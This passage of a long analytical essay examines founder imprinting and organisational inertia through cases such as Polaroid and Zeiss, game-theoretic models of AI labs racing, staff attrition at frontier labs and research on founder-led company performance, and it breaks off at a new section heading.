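The Stanford researchers measured ideas about employment. Polaroid is the best-known case of a company keeping its founder's ideas about the business itself. Edwin Land founded it in 1937, and it sold its first instant camera in 1948. Tripsas and Gavetti (2000), in *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia*, studied how its managers responded to digital photography.

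Polaroid anticipated the shift to digital imaging. Davies reports in *Polaroid*, a set of lecture slides for an MIT course, that the company set up a digital imaging group in 1981 and a microelectronics laboratory in 1986. By 1989 more than 40% of its research spending went to digital imaging. It had a prototype digital camera in 1992, according to Digitalkameramuseum's *Polaroid PDC-2000*, but did not announce the product until March 1996, partly because management held it back. In 1997 established products still brought in over 90% of revenue, and digital imaging had lost at least $120 million. Polaroid filed for bankruptcy in 2001.

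Tripsas and Gavetti explain this by the beliefs of Polaroid's managers, two of which conflicted in the case of digital cameras. The managers thought that large, long-term research projects produced great products, which then created their own markets, so they funded digital research generously. They also thought that a photography company made its profit on film, as a razor company does on blades, and that the camera was only a way to sell film. Because a digital camera uses no film, they had paid for a technology that, in their own view of the business, could not make much money.

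Polaroid's managers had reason to believe in film. The company's sales grew by 23% a year from the late 1940s to the late 1970s. It had no competitor in instant photography until Kodak entered in 1976, and within ten years it had forced Kodak out by enforcing its patents. This fits Stinchcombe's point about competition well, because for decades no rival was in a position to show Polaroid's managers another way to run the business.

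The dates weaken the case as evidence of imprinting. The company sold its first camera eleven years after it was founded, so its managers can't have learned to rely on film at the founding. The belief comes from the era of the founder, Land, who ran the company for more than forty years, though it did persist after he left in 1982.

Kodak's failure to make the transition from film also makes it harder to attribute Polaroid's failure to Land. Kodak had a different founder, but both companies earned their money from film, which may explain more than anything peculiar to Land. The Kodak case also shows how readily people settle on a story about failure. Vinokurova (2023), in *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal*, observes that most accounts blame inertia and describe a company that underestimated the coming change and invested too little in it. Polaroid's managers invested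 heavily, so a lack of investment can't explain that company's failure.

### How imprints change

Favero and colleagues describe several ways an imprint can change over time. It may persist but serve a new purpose. It may deepen, for instance through escalation of commitment, in which people put more into a failing course because they chose it or have already invested in it. It may fade after poor results or a change of management, or combine with a later imprint.

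In *Imprinting Beyond the Founding Phase*, De Cuyper, Clarysse and Phillips (2020) observed from the inside a social venture whose founders had left soon after starting it. The founders' values survived because ordinary members kept reinforcing them. The new leaders then reworked those values and attached their own aims to them. De Cuyper and colleagues call the result a "sedimented imprint", with new layers on top of the old. The original values were still there, but they had a different function and showed up in different ways.

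This was a single social venture, whose members had probably joined because they shared its values. Even so, it suggests that leaders who want a change may do better to present it as honoring the founding purpose than to attack that purpose. It also means that outsiders can't take unchanged language as proof that an organization hasn't changed. When Amodei said that Anthropic's new commitment on outside evaluators left its theory of change intact, the company could have been staying the same or changing in the way its staff would most easily accept.

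The German optics company Carl Zeiss shows that someone who joins a company later can shape it as deeply as a founder can. Its founder, Carl Zeiss, opened a workshop in Jena in 1846 and insisted on high precision, but the firm still designed its microscopes by trial and error. The physicist Ernst Abbe joined in 1866, and by 1872 he had worked out a theory that let the firm design lenses from scientific principles. The two men made these methods last by creating jobs and departments for calculation and technical drawing, teaching employees themselves, setting an example and writing down rules.

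In 1945 the American army moved 77 of Zeiss's most important staff out of Jena before Soviet forces took over the city. The firm's patent documents and technical drawings disappeared, but the staff knew its methods well enough to rebuild much of the old organisation in West Germany, including its scientific approach to design. Precision and good theory were still excellent ways to make microscopes, so this doesn't show that Zeiss was stuck in the past.

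If later leaders can add an imprint, founders might also choose one that makes change easier. The management scholar Peter Bryant has proposed that founders design new ventures to be adaptable.

### Survivors, hindsight and the founding environment

Researchers can usually study only companies that lasted long enough to be found. The Stanford team required at least ten employees, so it missed every company that collapsed before reaching that size. Suppose that 50 of 100 new companies change their blueprint and 50 keep it, and that 15 of the first group and 5 of the second fail before the researchers arrive. The researchers will find 35 companies that changed and 45 that did not, and conclude that 56% of blueprints last when the true figure is 50%. Survivorship can also make keeping a blueprint look safer than it is. Companies that kept a bad blueprint may have gone bankrupt early, so the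 surviving companies that never changed would mostly have good ones. The problem is worse in case studies, because historians are drawn to companies like Zeiss by how much of them lasted.

Hindsight is at least as serious a problem. Favero and colleagues cite Matthias Kipping and Behlül Üsdiken's complaint that many studies look back from the present to a simplified past and pay little attention to what happened in between. OpenAI's history is easy to explain in hindsight. It became a large business, so people can say that the imprint came from Altman's years at a startup investor, but if it had remained a charity, they would say that its nonprofit founding had imprinted it. Because imprinting fits both outcomes, it doesn't explain why one happened rather than the other.

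The remedy is to identify the supposed imprint from documents of the founding period before looking at what the company did later. The Stanford researchers couldn't do this, because they relied on founders' memories of their original intentions. But these recollections predicted how much administrative staff a company later had, while the current chief executive's blueprint did not, which makes it less likely that founders had adjusted their memories to fit the present. The evidence is better for the AI labs, because OpenAI's launch statement and Charter and Anthropic's *Core views* are all dated.

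Founders are also hard to separate from the conditions in which they founded their companies. Stinchcombe wrote mostly about conditions. Victoria Johnson, who studied the founding of the Paris Opera in the seventeenth century, argued that this emphasis understates the role of founders, since they choose which elements of their surroundings to build into their organisations, and powerful people around them influence the choice.

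To separate the founders' influence from that of the time and place, a researcher needs companies that started at about the same time and place under founders with different ideas. The Stanford project comes close, because it studied companies in one region and a few industries. But founders who wanted a commitment company may also have been better managers or had more patient investors. OpenAI and Anthropic are a harder case because their founders came from the same circles, had read the same warnings about AI and needed the same scarce chips. A belief that both companies share could therefore come from the founders or from the time and place.

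### Companies five to sixteen years old

DeepMind is sixteen years old, OpenAI almost eleven and Anthropic five. The Stanford companies were close to these ages, typically six when the researchers first visited and in some cases about sixteen when the project ended. But they were much smaller than the labs, and the typical company in the turnover study had about 40 employees. Stinchcombe's industries and the history of Zeiss are evidence of persistence over many decades, and they give little reason to expect a five-year-old company to be hard to change.

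The finding about long-serving staff probably also applies to frontier AI labs. People who know how to train large models can easily find other jobs today, as Silicon Valley's engineers could in the 1990s. The departure of Anthropic's founders from OpenAI fits the pattern of long-serving staff leaving when they think the company has broken its promises. A lab that recruited people to work carefully at the frontier could lose some of them if it became less careful, and others if it stopped working at the frontier. These staff might therefore protect the lab against mission drift, but also make it harder for the lab to change course.

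It is less clear that strategies persist in the same way. Hannan and colleagues recorded each company's business strategy as well as its blueprint, and found no systematic relation between the strategy that founders and chief executives described and how the company fared. Changing strategy may do little harm if employees don't regard the strategy as part of what they signed up for, but staff who joined a lab because of its founding thesis might see it that way. In 1984 Hannan and John Freeman argued that an organisation's mission is harder to change than anything else about it, including its form of authority, core technology and marketing. A founding thesis about AI risk is close to a mission in their sense, but the Stanford researchers never measured anything like it. The main evidence that beliefs about the outside world persist still comes from one camera company.

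Polaroid's managers paid for years of research into the technology that would replace their product, but did not let the results change their idea of the business. An AI lab could similarly spend heavily on safety research or outside evaluation and still treat every result as advice on how to stay at the frontier. To find out, one would have to look at what its managers did when a result was evidence against being at the frontier at all.

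A founder's departure may change less than people expect. Polaroid's managers kept Land's beliefs after he left, and the venture that De Cuyper and colleagues observed kept its founders' values after they left. Koray Kavukcuoglu has led Google DeepMind only since August 2026, but he had already worked there for more than a decade, so there is little reason to expect that the lab's ideas changed with its leader.

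## Why is the belief that one must race hard to revise?

Polaroid's managers believed that photography companies made their money on film, but their belief didn't stop customers from buying digital cameras. A lab's belief that its rivals will race can affect what those rivals do, because they are watching the lab. When the lab races, it gives them a reason to race too, and their response looks like proof that the belief was right. Staff who doubt the belief tend to leave, and a lab that acts on it signs contracts that make slowing down expensive.

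### A belief that makes itself true

In this model, two labs each choose either to race or to pace. Pacing means developing AI slowly enough for safety work to keep up. The table gives one lab's payoffs, and the other lab's are the mirror image.

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab paces | 10 | 0 |
| Lab races | 7 | 4 |

The numbers are invented. They represent a lab whose first choice is for both labs to pace, because a race could end in disaster for everyone, and whose last choice is to pace while its rival takes the market.

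Let p be the probability the lab assigns to its rival pacing. Pacing is worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 7p + 4(1 − p), or 4 + 3p. Pacing is better only if p is above 4/7, about 57%.

If both labs put p at 0.5, pacing is worth 5 and racing 5.5, so both race. Each gets 4 instead of the 10 it would have got if both had paced, and each sees its rival race, as it feared. If both put p at 0.6, pacing is worth 6 and racing 5.8, so both pace, and each concludes that its rival is fairly reasonable. The two cases differ only in the labs' expectations.

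Suppose the payoff for racing alone rises from 7 to 12, perhaps because the winner would dominate the market for good. Racing is then worth 4 + 8p, which is more than 10p at every possible p. Even a lab that was certain its rival would pace would race, because it would get 12 instead of 10. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and changing a lab's beliefs about its rival would not be enough to stop it racing. Under a binding agreement that fined a lab 5 for racing, racing would yield 7 if the rival paced and −1 if the rival raced, while pacing would yield 10 or 0. Both labs would then pace, whatever they believed about each other.

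So a founder who won't become more optimistic about rivals may be making a serious mistake in the first game, but in the second, more optimism would make no difference. The founders' statements don't settle which game they think they are in. At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis answered "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if everybody else joined, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*. That fits the first game, but a lab in the second would also welcome a pause that bound everyone. Amodei agreed that a slower pace would be better but added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". He sounds more like a player in the second game, although labs in the first would also want some way to check on each other.

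### Skimping on safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of an AI race, which predates most of the labs. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. Here e measures enmity, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

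A team that cuts its safety slightly is a little more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it would have won anyway. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, these two effects balance at a safety level of s = µ/(en). If this value exceeds 1, every team chooses full safety.

With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of s = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. More information can increase the risk. If the two teams know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a close rival takes fewer safety precautions to stay ahead.

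Whenever some risk remains in the no-information case, the model works like the second game. Two teams with e = 1 would each do twice as well if both chose full safety, but either could then gain by skimping on safety. A rival's promise to be careful would not change that incentive.

Lower enmity (e) would reduce the risk, and enmity is partly a matter of belief. If the two teams thought a rival's success was only half as bad as a disaster, both would choose full safety and the risk would disappear. The founders' opinions of each other's character may therefore matter as much as their forecasts of each other's behaviour. Musk told Brockman in 2016 that a DeepMind victory would be very bad news, which implies a high e. The same opinion makes cooperation harder in the two-lab game. If pacing alone is worth −5 instead of 0, because a lab expects its rival to do terrible things with its lead,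 the lab will pace only if p is above 75%.

### Which game are the labs playing?

Analysts who have asked this question mostly disagree about the payoffs. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) consider a race between states to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. They argue that if the winner could defeat any army, as people who favour such a race usually assume, then losing control of the system would endanger the state that built it, and other states might go to war to stop the project. So each state should prefer to hold back if it expects the others to, as in the first game. They illustrate this with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 1 for mutual racing, 2 for racing alone and 0 for restraint alone. With these numbers, a state should hold back whenever p, the probability that its rival holds back, is above 1/9, even if it thinks its rival will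 probably race.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also rejects the prisoner's dilemma, arguing that the prize may be smaller than people assume and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) instead treats the contest as nearly winner-takes-all and finds that racing is the only rational strategy, even when a disaster would ruin both sides. In that model, agreeing to share enough of the prize removes the problem, as a fine does in the second game.

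Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, derive both racing and pausing from one model by varying the assumptions. They assume that a state that races runs a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both states think losing control would be bad enough, both pause. If they think it would be somewhat less bad, they can end up in a trust game, and if they think it would be less bad still, they race. A forced race is most likely when the two states are nearly level, as the leading American labs roughly are.

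Most of this work is about states, but the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh have modelled companies that care only about profit. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose how fast to improve their AI while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed. When the leading firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. If that risk is low, the firms can't sustain permanent pacing. If it is high, constant racing is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing and racing are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects.

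In this model, greater danger makes pacing easier to sustain, even for firms that don't care about anybody else. A founder who fears AI and still expects a race therefore needs a further reason, such as thinking that rivals are reckless or don't see the danger. Secrecy could be another reason. When firms can see a rival's AI model only after its release, a firm that cheats builds up a lead before anyone notices, and at intermediate risk a long enough delay in detection makes pacing impossible.

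Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, add distrust. Each firm thinks the other may be a "crazy" type that never stops. In their worked example, if a firm takes two time periods on average to notice that its rival has stopped, their formulas give these results:

- If each firm thinks there is less than about a 9% chance that the other is rational, both race until disaster strikes, even if both are in fact rational.
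- Between about 9% and 17%, rational firms may either stop at once or race forever.
- Above that, the chance that two rational firms race forever shrinks quickly as trust grows.

The thresholds are this low because disaster in the example is very likely unless both firms stop. Faster news about the rival doesn't always help, since it also gives each firm a reason to wait for the other to stop first.

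*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers a little evidence on how real people behave in such games. Its 338 participants played a race in pairs. In each round a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. Unsafe moves also paid more, but they raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The planned tests found no effects. Players took as many unsafe moves under a 90% maximum as under 60%, and their general taste for risk didn't predict their choices. In a later exploratory analysis, the odds of an unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high after the opponent had made one, and players who fell behind also tended to take more risks. Strangers playing for small sums are a poor guide to how Altman and Amodei behave, and exploratory findings often fail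 to replicate, but the pattern is what the first game would lead us to expect.

### Who joins and who leaves

A lab's beliefs about its rivals also depend on whom it employs. In 1987 the psychologist Benjamin Schneider proposed that organisations become more uniform through attraction, selection and attrition. People apply to places whose goals appeal to them, managers hire applicants who seem to fit, and employees who don't fit leave. Schneider traced those goals to the founder, and warned that an organisation full of similar people might fail to adapt when its surroundings changed. In 1998 he and colleagues compared the personality types of about 13,000 managers at 142 American organisations and found that managers at the same organisation resembled each other more than chance would explain. This supports the uniformity he predicted, but it doesn't show which of the three processes produced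 it, and the study measured personality rather than opinions.

The share of doubters in a lab can fall quickly even if nobody changes their mind or is fired for dissent. Suppose 40 of a lab's 100 employees doubt that it should race. Each year 30% of the doubters and 10% of the others leave, and one in five of the replacements is a doubter. After four years about 17 doubters remain. A chief executive who then asked around would find that most people agreed with the strategy, and might take this as evidence that it was sound.

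OpenAI has lost several groups of people who wanted more caution. Amodei and the other founders of Anthropic left in 2020 and 2021. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team responsible for controlling AI systems smarter than people, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI then disbanded the team. Leike wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and joined Anthropic the same month. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left that spring, told Fortune in August that about half of the staff working on long-term safety had left.

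Some of the people who left OpenAI joined Anthropic, another frontier lab. They thought OpenAI was careless, but they still thought careful people should build frontier AI. Their departure therefore probably made views within OpenAI more uniform without weakening the industry's belief in racing.

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at the two companies, then resigned from Anthropic as well, in September 2026. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a statement reproduced in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026). He was leaving the industry altogether, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). About two weeks earlier, Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, a group that evaluates AI companies' models. "Competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety,"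 he wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026). By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken" (*OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, Digital Market Reports, 2026).

The reaction to Coxon's resignation counts against the simplest version of Schneider's account. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that important staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning. One who stayed was Evan Hubinger, who leads work on testing whether safety methods hold up. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that he put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe.

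Anthropic clearly employs people who think AI is dangerous. If it filters for anything, it is probably for the founders' further belief that the danger is a reason to be at the frontier. People who accept the danger but reject that conclusion have little reason to apply. Fast growth also brings in many people who have no strong view on either question and see the lab as a well-paid job with interesting colleagues. They are more likely to contribute to mission drift than to defend the founding thesis.

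### Should the doubters stay?

In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to create modern AI, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, addressed to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work" (Bengio, 2026). He admitted that he had once played down colleagues' warnings himself, "believing what I needed to believe" so that he could go on with work he loved. This explanation differs from Schneider's. Even if nobody ever left a lab, its staff might come to believe in racing to avoid thinking badly of their own work.

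The argument for staying is that if a careful researcher resigns and a less careful one takes over, the model comes out on the same day with worse testing. Employees who stay can also see problems that the company doesn't publish, and can object before a decision is made. Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that when the members who care most about quality leave first, the organisation loses the people who would have complained the loudest. By that logic, if only some employees answer Bengio's appeal, the labs could become more committed to racing.

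But the replacement argument has the same weakness as the founders' reasoning about rivals, because one resignation changes little but a few hundred at once might delay a model by months. Good researchers are scarce, so a credible threat to leave also gives those who stay some influence. Some of those who leave may be able to inspect a lab's models as outside evaluators.

The answer probably depends on the job. Someone who makes models more capable adds to the race every day and can't easily claim that staying is a form of dissent. An alignment researcher or tester has a better case, provided their reports sometimes change managers' decisions. An employee who can't remember the last time that happened has more reason to take Bengio's appeal seriously.

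### Money already committed

The classic evidence on escalation of commitment comes from a 1976 experiment by the management scholar Barry Staw, in which 240 business students played the financial vice-president of a company. Half chose which of two divisions should get $10 million for research, and the other half learned that somebody else had chosen. Each student then read that the chosen division had done either well or badly over the next five years, and split another $20 million between the two divisions.

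Students whose own choice had turned out badly gave that division about $13 million on average. The other three groups averaged between about $8 million and $9.5 million. Bad news made people put in noticeably more money, but mainly when they had made the original decision.

That fits companies whose founders chose the strategy and still run them, as Altman, Amodei and Musk do. But the students weren't risking their own money, and giving more to a struggling division can be sensible if it needs the money more. Later research mostly supports Staw. Dustin Sleesman and colleagues pooled 166 samples in 2012 and found that people tended to invest more when they were responsible for the first decision and when they had already spent more. But Daniel Friedman and colleagues (2007) had people search for treasure in a computer game and found that money already spent had only small and erratic effects.

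Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput found something similar outside the laboratory in 1997. They followed 132 Californian banks for nine years. After senior managers left, banks were quicker to admit that loans had gone bad. Managers were apparently slow to write off bad loans they had made, while their successors had no reason to defend them. New leaders didn't help at Polaroid, but a bad theory of the business is probably harder to recognise than a bad loan.

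The labs' largest commitments are contracts for computing power. Anthropic's total as much as $517 billion, and OpenAI's may be larger. Altman wrote in November 2025 that OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that the money behind the labs "will not let the companies slow down".

This claim is too strong. In the two-lab game, a bill that a lab must pay whether it races or paces lowers all four of its payoffs equally, so it doesn't affect the lab's choice. The contracts matter only if pacing makes them harder to pay, for example because customers switch to another developer's newer model. If this lowers a lab's payoff from pacing by 2, the lab needs p above 6/7, or 86%, before it will pace, up from 57%. If it lowers the payoff by 3, no degree of trust is enough to make pacing the better choice.

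A manager with no attachment to past decisions would respond to these costs in the same way, so the response is not escalation in Staw's sense. The contracts also don't force a lab to train a more capable model, because it can use its chips to run the models it already sells or to do safety research. But rivals read about the contracts too, and a lab that has just agreed to pay for years of computing power looks like it intends to race. Each deal therefore gives its competitors a reason to lower their own p.

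### What if the belief is correct?

In September 2026, Bengio told governments that the companies "say they are locked in a race" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). That may be an accurate description, even if it also sounds like an excuse. A founder who watched Musk call for a pause in 2023 and then start a lab had evidence that rivals won't hold back, so it would be unfair to call that founder's belief lock-in.

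The number of labs makes the pessimistic view more reasonable. Suppose a lab has four rivals, each equally likely to pace and deciding independently, and a single racer is enough to spoil the result. The chance that all four pace is above 4/7 (about 57%) only if each is at least 87% likely to do so. A founder who thought each rival 80% likely to pace would put the chance that all four did at 41%, and would be right to race.

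A rival's racing shows only what it does while others race. Some rivals might race whatever happens, and others might hold back if everyone else did. Both kinds race as long as the lab itself does, so the lab can't tell from their behaviour which kind it faces. A founder who thought the two equally likely in 2016 should have learned almost nothing about which was right from ten years of watching competitors release models. Hao's account of the years before ChatGPT is more informative, because it describes Google and Meta holding back until somebody else had moved. This suggests that at least some rivals would have held back if everyone else had, although they may just not have seen the commercial value yet.

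To find out whether it must race, a lab would have to slow down visibly for a while and see who followed. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case at intermediate risk in which the leader slows until its rival catches up and then races again, while the rival never slows. The leader's payoff falls from 0.3448 to 0.3396, or about 1.5%. That is a small loss for learning whether the race is necessary, but the leader in the example can watch its rival perfectly and return to full speed at once. A real lab would lose more if its researchers and customers left while it was slow.

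## Do founder-led companies perform better, and do they change course better?

If the people who chose a strategy are slow to give it up, the obvious remedy is to replace them. *The Founder's Dilemma* (Wasserman, 2011), a study of 212 American start-ups, found that half of the founders were no longer chief executive by the time their company was three years old, and fewer than a quarter led it onto the stock market. Frontier AI developers are unusual because a founder still runs four of the five.

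Whether that makes companies perform better is a separate question from whether it makes them better at changing course. A company can earn a great deal by sticking to one plan, or go bankrupt despite changing its plan every year. Nearly all the research is about performance, probably because share prices and bankruptcies are easier to measure than changes in strategy.

### Founders at large listed companies

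The results most favorable to founders come from studies of large companies. *Founder-CEOs, Investment Decisions, and Stock Market Performance* (Fahlenbrach, 2009) covered 2,327 large listed American companies from 1992 to 2002, 361 of which had a founder as chief executive for at least part of that time. An equal investment in each founder-led company from 1993 to 2002 would have earned 8.3% a year more than a standard model of share returns predicts. After Fahlenbrach allowed for industry, company age, the chief executive's tenure and shareholding, and other characteristics, the advantage was still 4.4% a year, which compounds to about 54% over ten years.

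This result is strange because anyone can look up whether a founder runs a listed company. If investors had known that founders improve a company's performance, they would have bid up the shares in advance, and later returns would have been ordinary. An advantage this large means that founder-led companies kept beating investors' expectations for a decade. Fahlenbrach looked for reasons and found none that could explain the size of the effect. It may be specific to the 1990s, when computers and electronics boomed and founders ran an unusually large share of the companies in both industries. Controlling for industry should remove most of the boom's influence on the result, but perhaps not all.

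More recent data give this suspicion some support. *Founder-CEOs and Firm Value*, a master's thesis by Pettersson and Zymeri (2026), found no reliable advantage in returns for founder-led companies among 1,578 American companies between 2010 and 2024. Investors did value founder-led companies more highly relative to their assets, even when the thesis compared the same company under its founder and under a successor. But the sample has almost exactly fifteen yearly records per company over fifteen years, so companies that collapsed or were sold during that time must be mostly missing.

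The founder's advantage may also be short-lived. *How Long Should a Founder Remain CEO?* (Hendricks, Howell and Bingham, 2021) used share prices and accounts from more than 2,000 listed companies. Founder-led companies did better on average, but the difference had disappeared three years after listing. According to *When's the right time for a CEO to step down?* in Becker's Hospital Review, founder-led companies had valuations about 10% higher at listing, but founders began to reduce their company's value after the third year. Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Len Schleifer of Regeneron were exceptions. Alternatively, investors may overvalue founders when a company lists and later correct this, in which case the founder's real contribution might never have changed.

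Most of Fahlenbrach's founder-led companies dated from before 1981, so many had probably been listed for much longer than three years, and they still did well. But his sample contains only companies that had already become large, and a founder who is still in charge by then is more likely to be unusually capable, like Jeff Bezos.

### When founders die

None of this shows whether founders make companies successful or merely stay on at successful ones, since a founder who expects the company to do well over the next decade has more reason to stay. To separate the two explanations, economists look for founders who left for reasons unrelated to the business, and deaths meet that condition best.

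*Do Entrepreneurs Matter?* (Becker and Hvide, 2015) studied companies that started in Norway between 1999 and 2007. It matched 205 companies whose founding majority owner had died by the end of 2010 with similar companies whose owner had not. A founder's death cut survival by about 25% and doubled the chance of bankruptcy. Sales fell sharply and showed no sign of recovering four or five years later. The death of a chief executive who hadn't founded the company did much less harm, so the shock of losing a leader can't be the whole explanation. *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance*, a later version of the paper with nearly 1,500 deaths, puts the average loss of sales at larger start-ups at about 60%.

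Most of these companies were tiny. In the first version, a company with nine employees was in the largest fifth of the sample, and Becker and Hvide found no effect in that fifth. The harm was also smaller at companies more than seven years old. At listed companies, a founder's death may even benefit shareholders. Becker and Hvide cite a 1985 study by Johnson and colleagues of senior managers' deaths at 53 American companies. Share prices fell on average when a chief executive died, but they rose when the chief executive was also the founder. Investors apparently thought those founders had stayed too long, or that somebody could now buy the company.

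Fitzgerald (2022), in *'Til death do us part*, applied the method to more than 200 founders of listed American companies who died or became too ill to continue. He paired each company with one of similar size in the same industry whose founder stayed. After losing their founders, the companies produced about 10% less innovation of their own, although they spent about as much on research as before. They were also 50% more likely to buy other companies, mainly to get new technology, and investors viewed these purchases more favorably than those made by founders. They took on more debt and kept larger, more stable management teams.

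The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, and Fitzgerald found no significant difference in overall value. With about 200 cases, he could have missed a moderate difference. His method also measures the effect of founders who were still in the job when they fell ill, who may not resemble the larger number who had left earlier. But his study is the best evidence available on mature companies, and it suggests that founders and professional managers are good at different things.

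Early employees, like founders, can be hard for a young company to replace. In *Early Joiners and Startup Performance*, Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues (2023) found that when an employee who had joined an American start-up in its first year died, the company's employment and revenue were lower for at least ten years. The death of a later recruit did only slight, temporary damage. Some of the success that people credit to a founder's vision may therefore come from the whole group that was there at the start.

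### When investors replace the founder

Founders are more often replaced by investors who think the company has outgrown them than lost to death. In *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, Ewens and Marx (2018) studied whether replacing founders helps, using data on 11,929 venture-backed American companies, about 15% of which replaced at least one founder. The companies that did so were less likely to go public or find a good buyer, but this does not show that replacement hurt them, because investors often replace a founder when the company is already in trouble.

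To separate the two, Ewens and Marx used changes in the law on non-compete agreements, which stop people from leaving one company to work for a rival. Fourteen states made these agreements easier or harder to enforce. Where they became harder to enforce, start-ups could hire outside executives more easily and replaced more founders, for reasons unrelated to the company's performance. These replacements made a stock market listing or an attractive sale more likely. The effect was larger when the founder had held a top job, and when the founder left the company altogether.

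Non-compete law affects more than the hiring of chief executives, which weakens this result. When a state stops enforcing these agreements, start-ups can also recruit engineers from competitors more easily, and competitors can more easily hire engineers away from them. Either could change a start-up's prospects without any founder leaving. The result also applies mainly to companies that wanted a new leader and were waiting for a suitable one, which are the companies most likely to benefit from a change.

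Wasserman returned to the subject in *The Throne vs. the Kingdom* (2017), with a much larger survey of 6,130 American start-ups. The study counted two levels of founder control, which were keeping the chief executive's job and keeping a majority on the board. Each level was associated with a valuation 17% to 22% lower, so a founder who kept both would have a company worth roughly 31% to 39% less. The pattern was strongest in companies at least three years old. Some start-ups answered the survey in more than one year, so Wasserman could compare each of them with itself over time, which rules out explanations based on a company's permanent features.

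Wasserman's explanation is that a growing company needs money and experienced people, and those who supply them want a say in return. He doesn't conclude that founders make bad decisions. One founder in his article, Lew Cirne of Wily Technology, gave investors three of five board seats and lost the top job, and the company later sold for $375 million. The founder of Steria, a computer services company, refused outside capital and stayed in charge, but the company grew slowly. OpenAI's founders faced the same choice in 2017, when they needed far more money than donors would give and Musk wanted control in exchange for staying.

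The evidence least favorable to founders concerns day-to-day management. *Are Founder CEOs Good Managers?* (Bennett, Lawrence and Sadun, 2017) draws on interviews with plant managers at about 13,400 manufacturers in 32 countries. The interviewers scored each company from 1 to 5 on eighteen practices, such as tracking output and promoting people on merit, without telling the managers. Companies whose founder was both owner and chief executive averaged 2.5, against just under 3.0 for the rest. Scores usually rose after the founder sold.

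Founder-led manufacturers tend to be smaller and younger, and more of them are in poor countries. Once Bennett and colleagues allowed for these and other differences, less than a quarter of the gap remained. They state that their figures are correlations and can't show that founders cause bad management. Bennett was less careful in Quartz's *We finally have proof that visionary founders make the worst CEOs*, calling founders "by far the worst type of CEO". The practices on the list are those of a well-run factory, and a research lab might not need some of them.

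### Why the results conflict

Some of these studies' results differ only because the studies cover companies of different ages. Losing the founder nearly destroys a Norwegian company with four employees, but a listed company has other people who know the customers and the technology. Wasserman's valuations and the share prices after listing also fit a pattern in which a founder is worth a lot early on and less later.

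Simple comparisons and more sophisticated ones point in opposite directions in Ewens and Marx's data, and age doesn't explain why. Fitzgerald writes the observed gap between founder-led companies and others as the effect of having a founder plus the gap that would exist even if professionals ran them all. The second term is selection bias, and it can be positive or negative. Chen and Thompson (2021), in *New Firm Performance and the Replacement of Founder-CEOs*, argue that it can be both at once. They attribute replacement partly to mismatches between the quality of a business and the ability of its founder, with more able managers replacing weak founders and less able ones replacing strong founders. They therefore expected replacement to be most common at the worst and the best performers among 4,172 Danish start-ups. Companies that replaced their founder were much more likely to fail, but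 the ones that survived grew considerably faster. Whether replacing founders looks like a mistake or a good idea in this sample depends on whether a researcher measures failure or growth.

Survivorship bias makes this worse. Suppose 100 start-ups keep their founders in charge and 100 hire professional managers. Ten of the founder-led companies go public, each worth $1 billion. Twenty of the professionally run ones do, each worth $600 million. The rest end up worth nothing. Someone who studies only the listed companies will find that the founder-led ones are worth two-thirds more. But the average founder-led start-up was worth $100 million and the average professionally run one $120 million, so an investor choosing at the start should have preferred the professionally run ones.

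Gloger's 2026 master's thesis, *Does hiring a professional CEO at the founding stage improve startup outcomes*, compared 7,143 venture-backed American and European companies. The founder-led ones had nearly twice the odds of failing, but those that went public had about twice the valuation. These figures probably miss most of the failures. Gloger could confirm only 132, under 2% of the sample, whereas an earlier study cited by Ewens and Marx found that 75% of venture-backed start-ups ended up worth nothing. Many of Gloger's companies were still young when the data ended, but that can't account for so large a difference.

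### Do founders help a company change?

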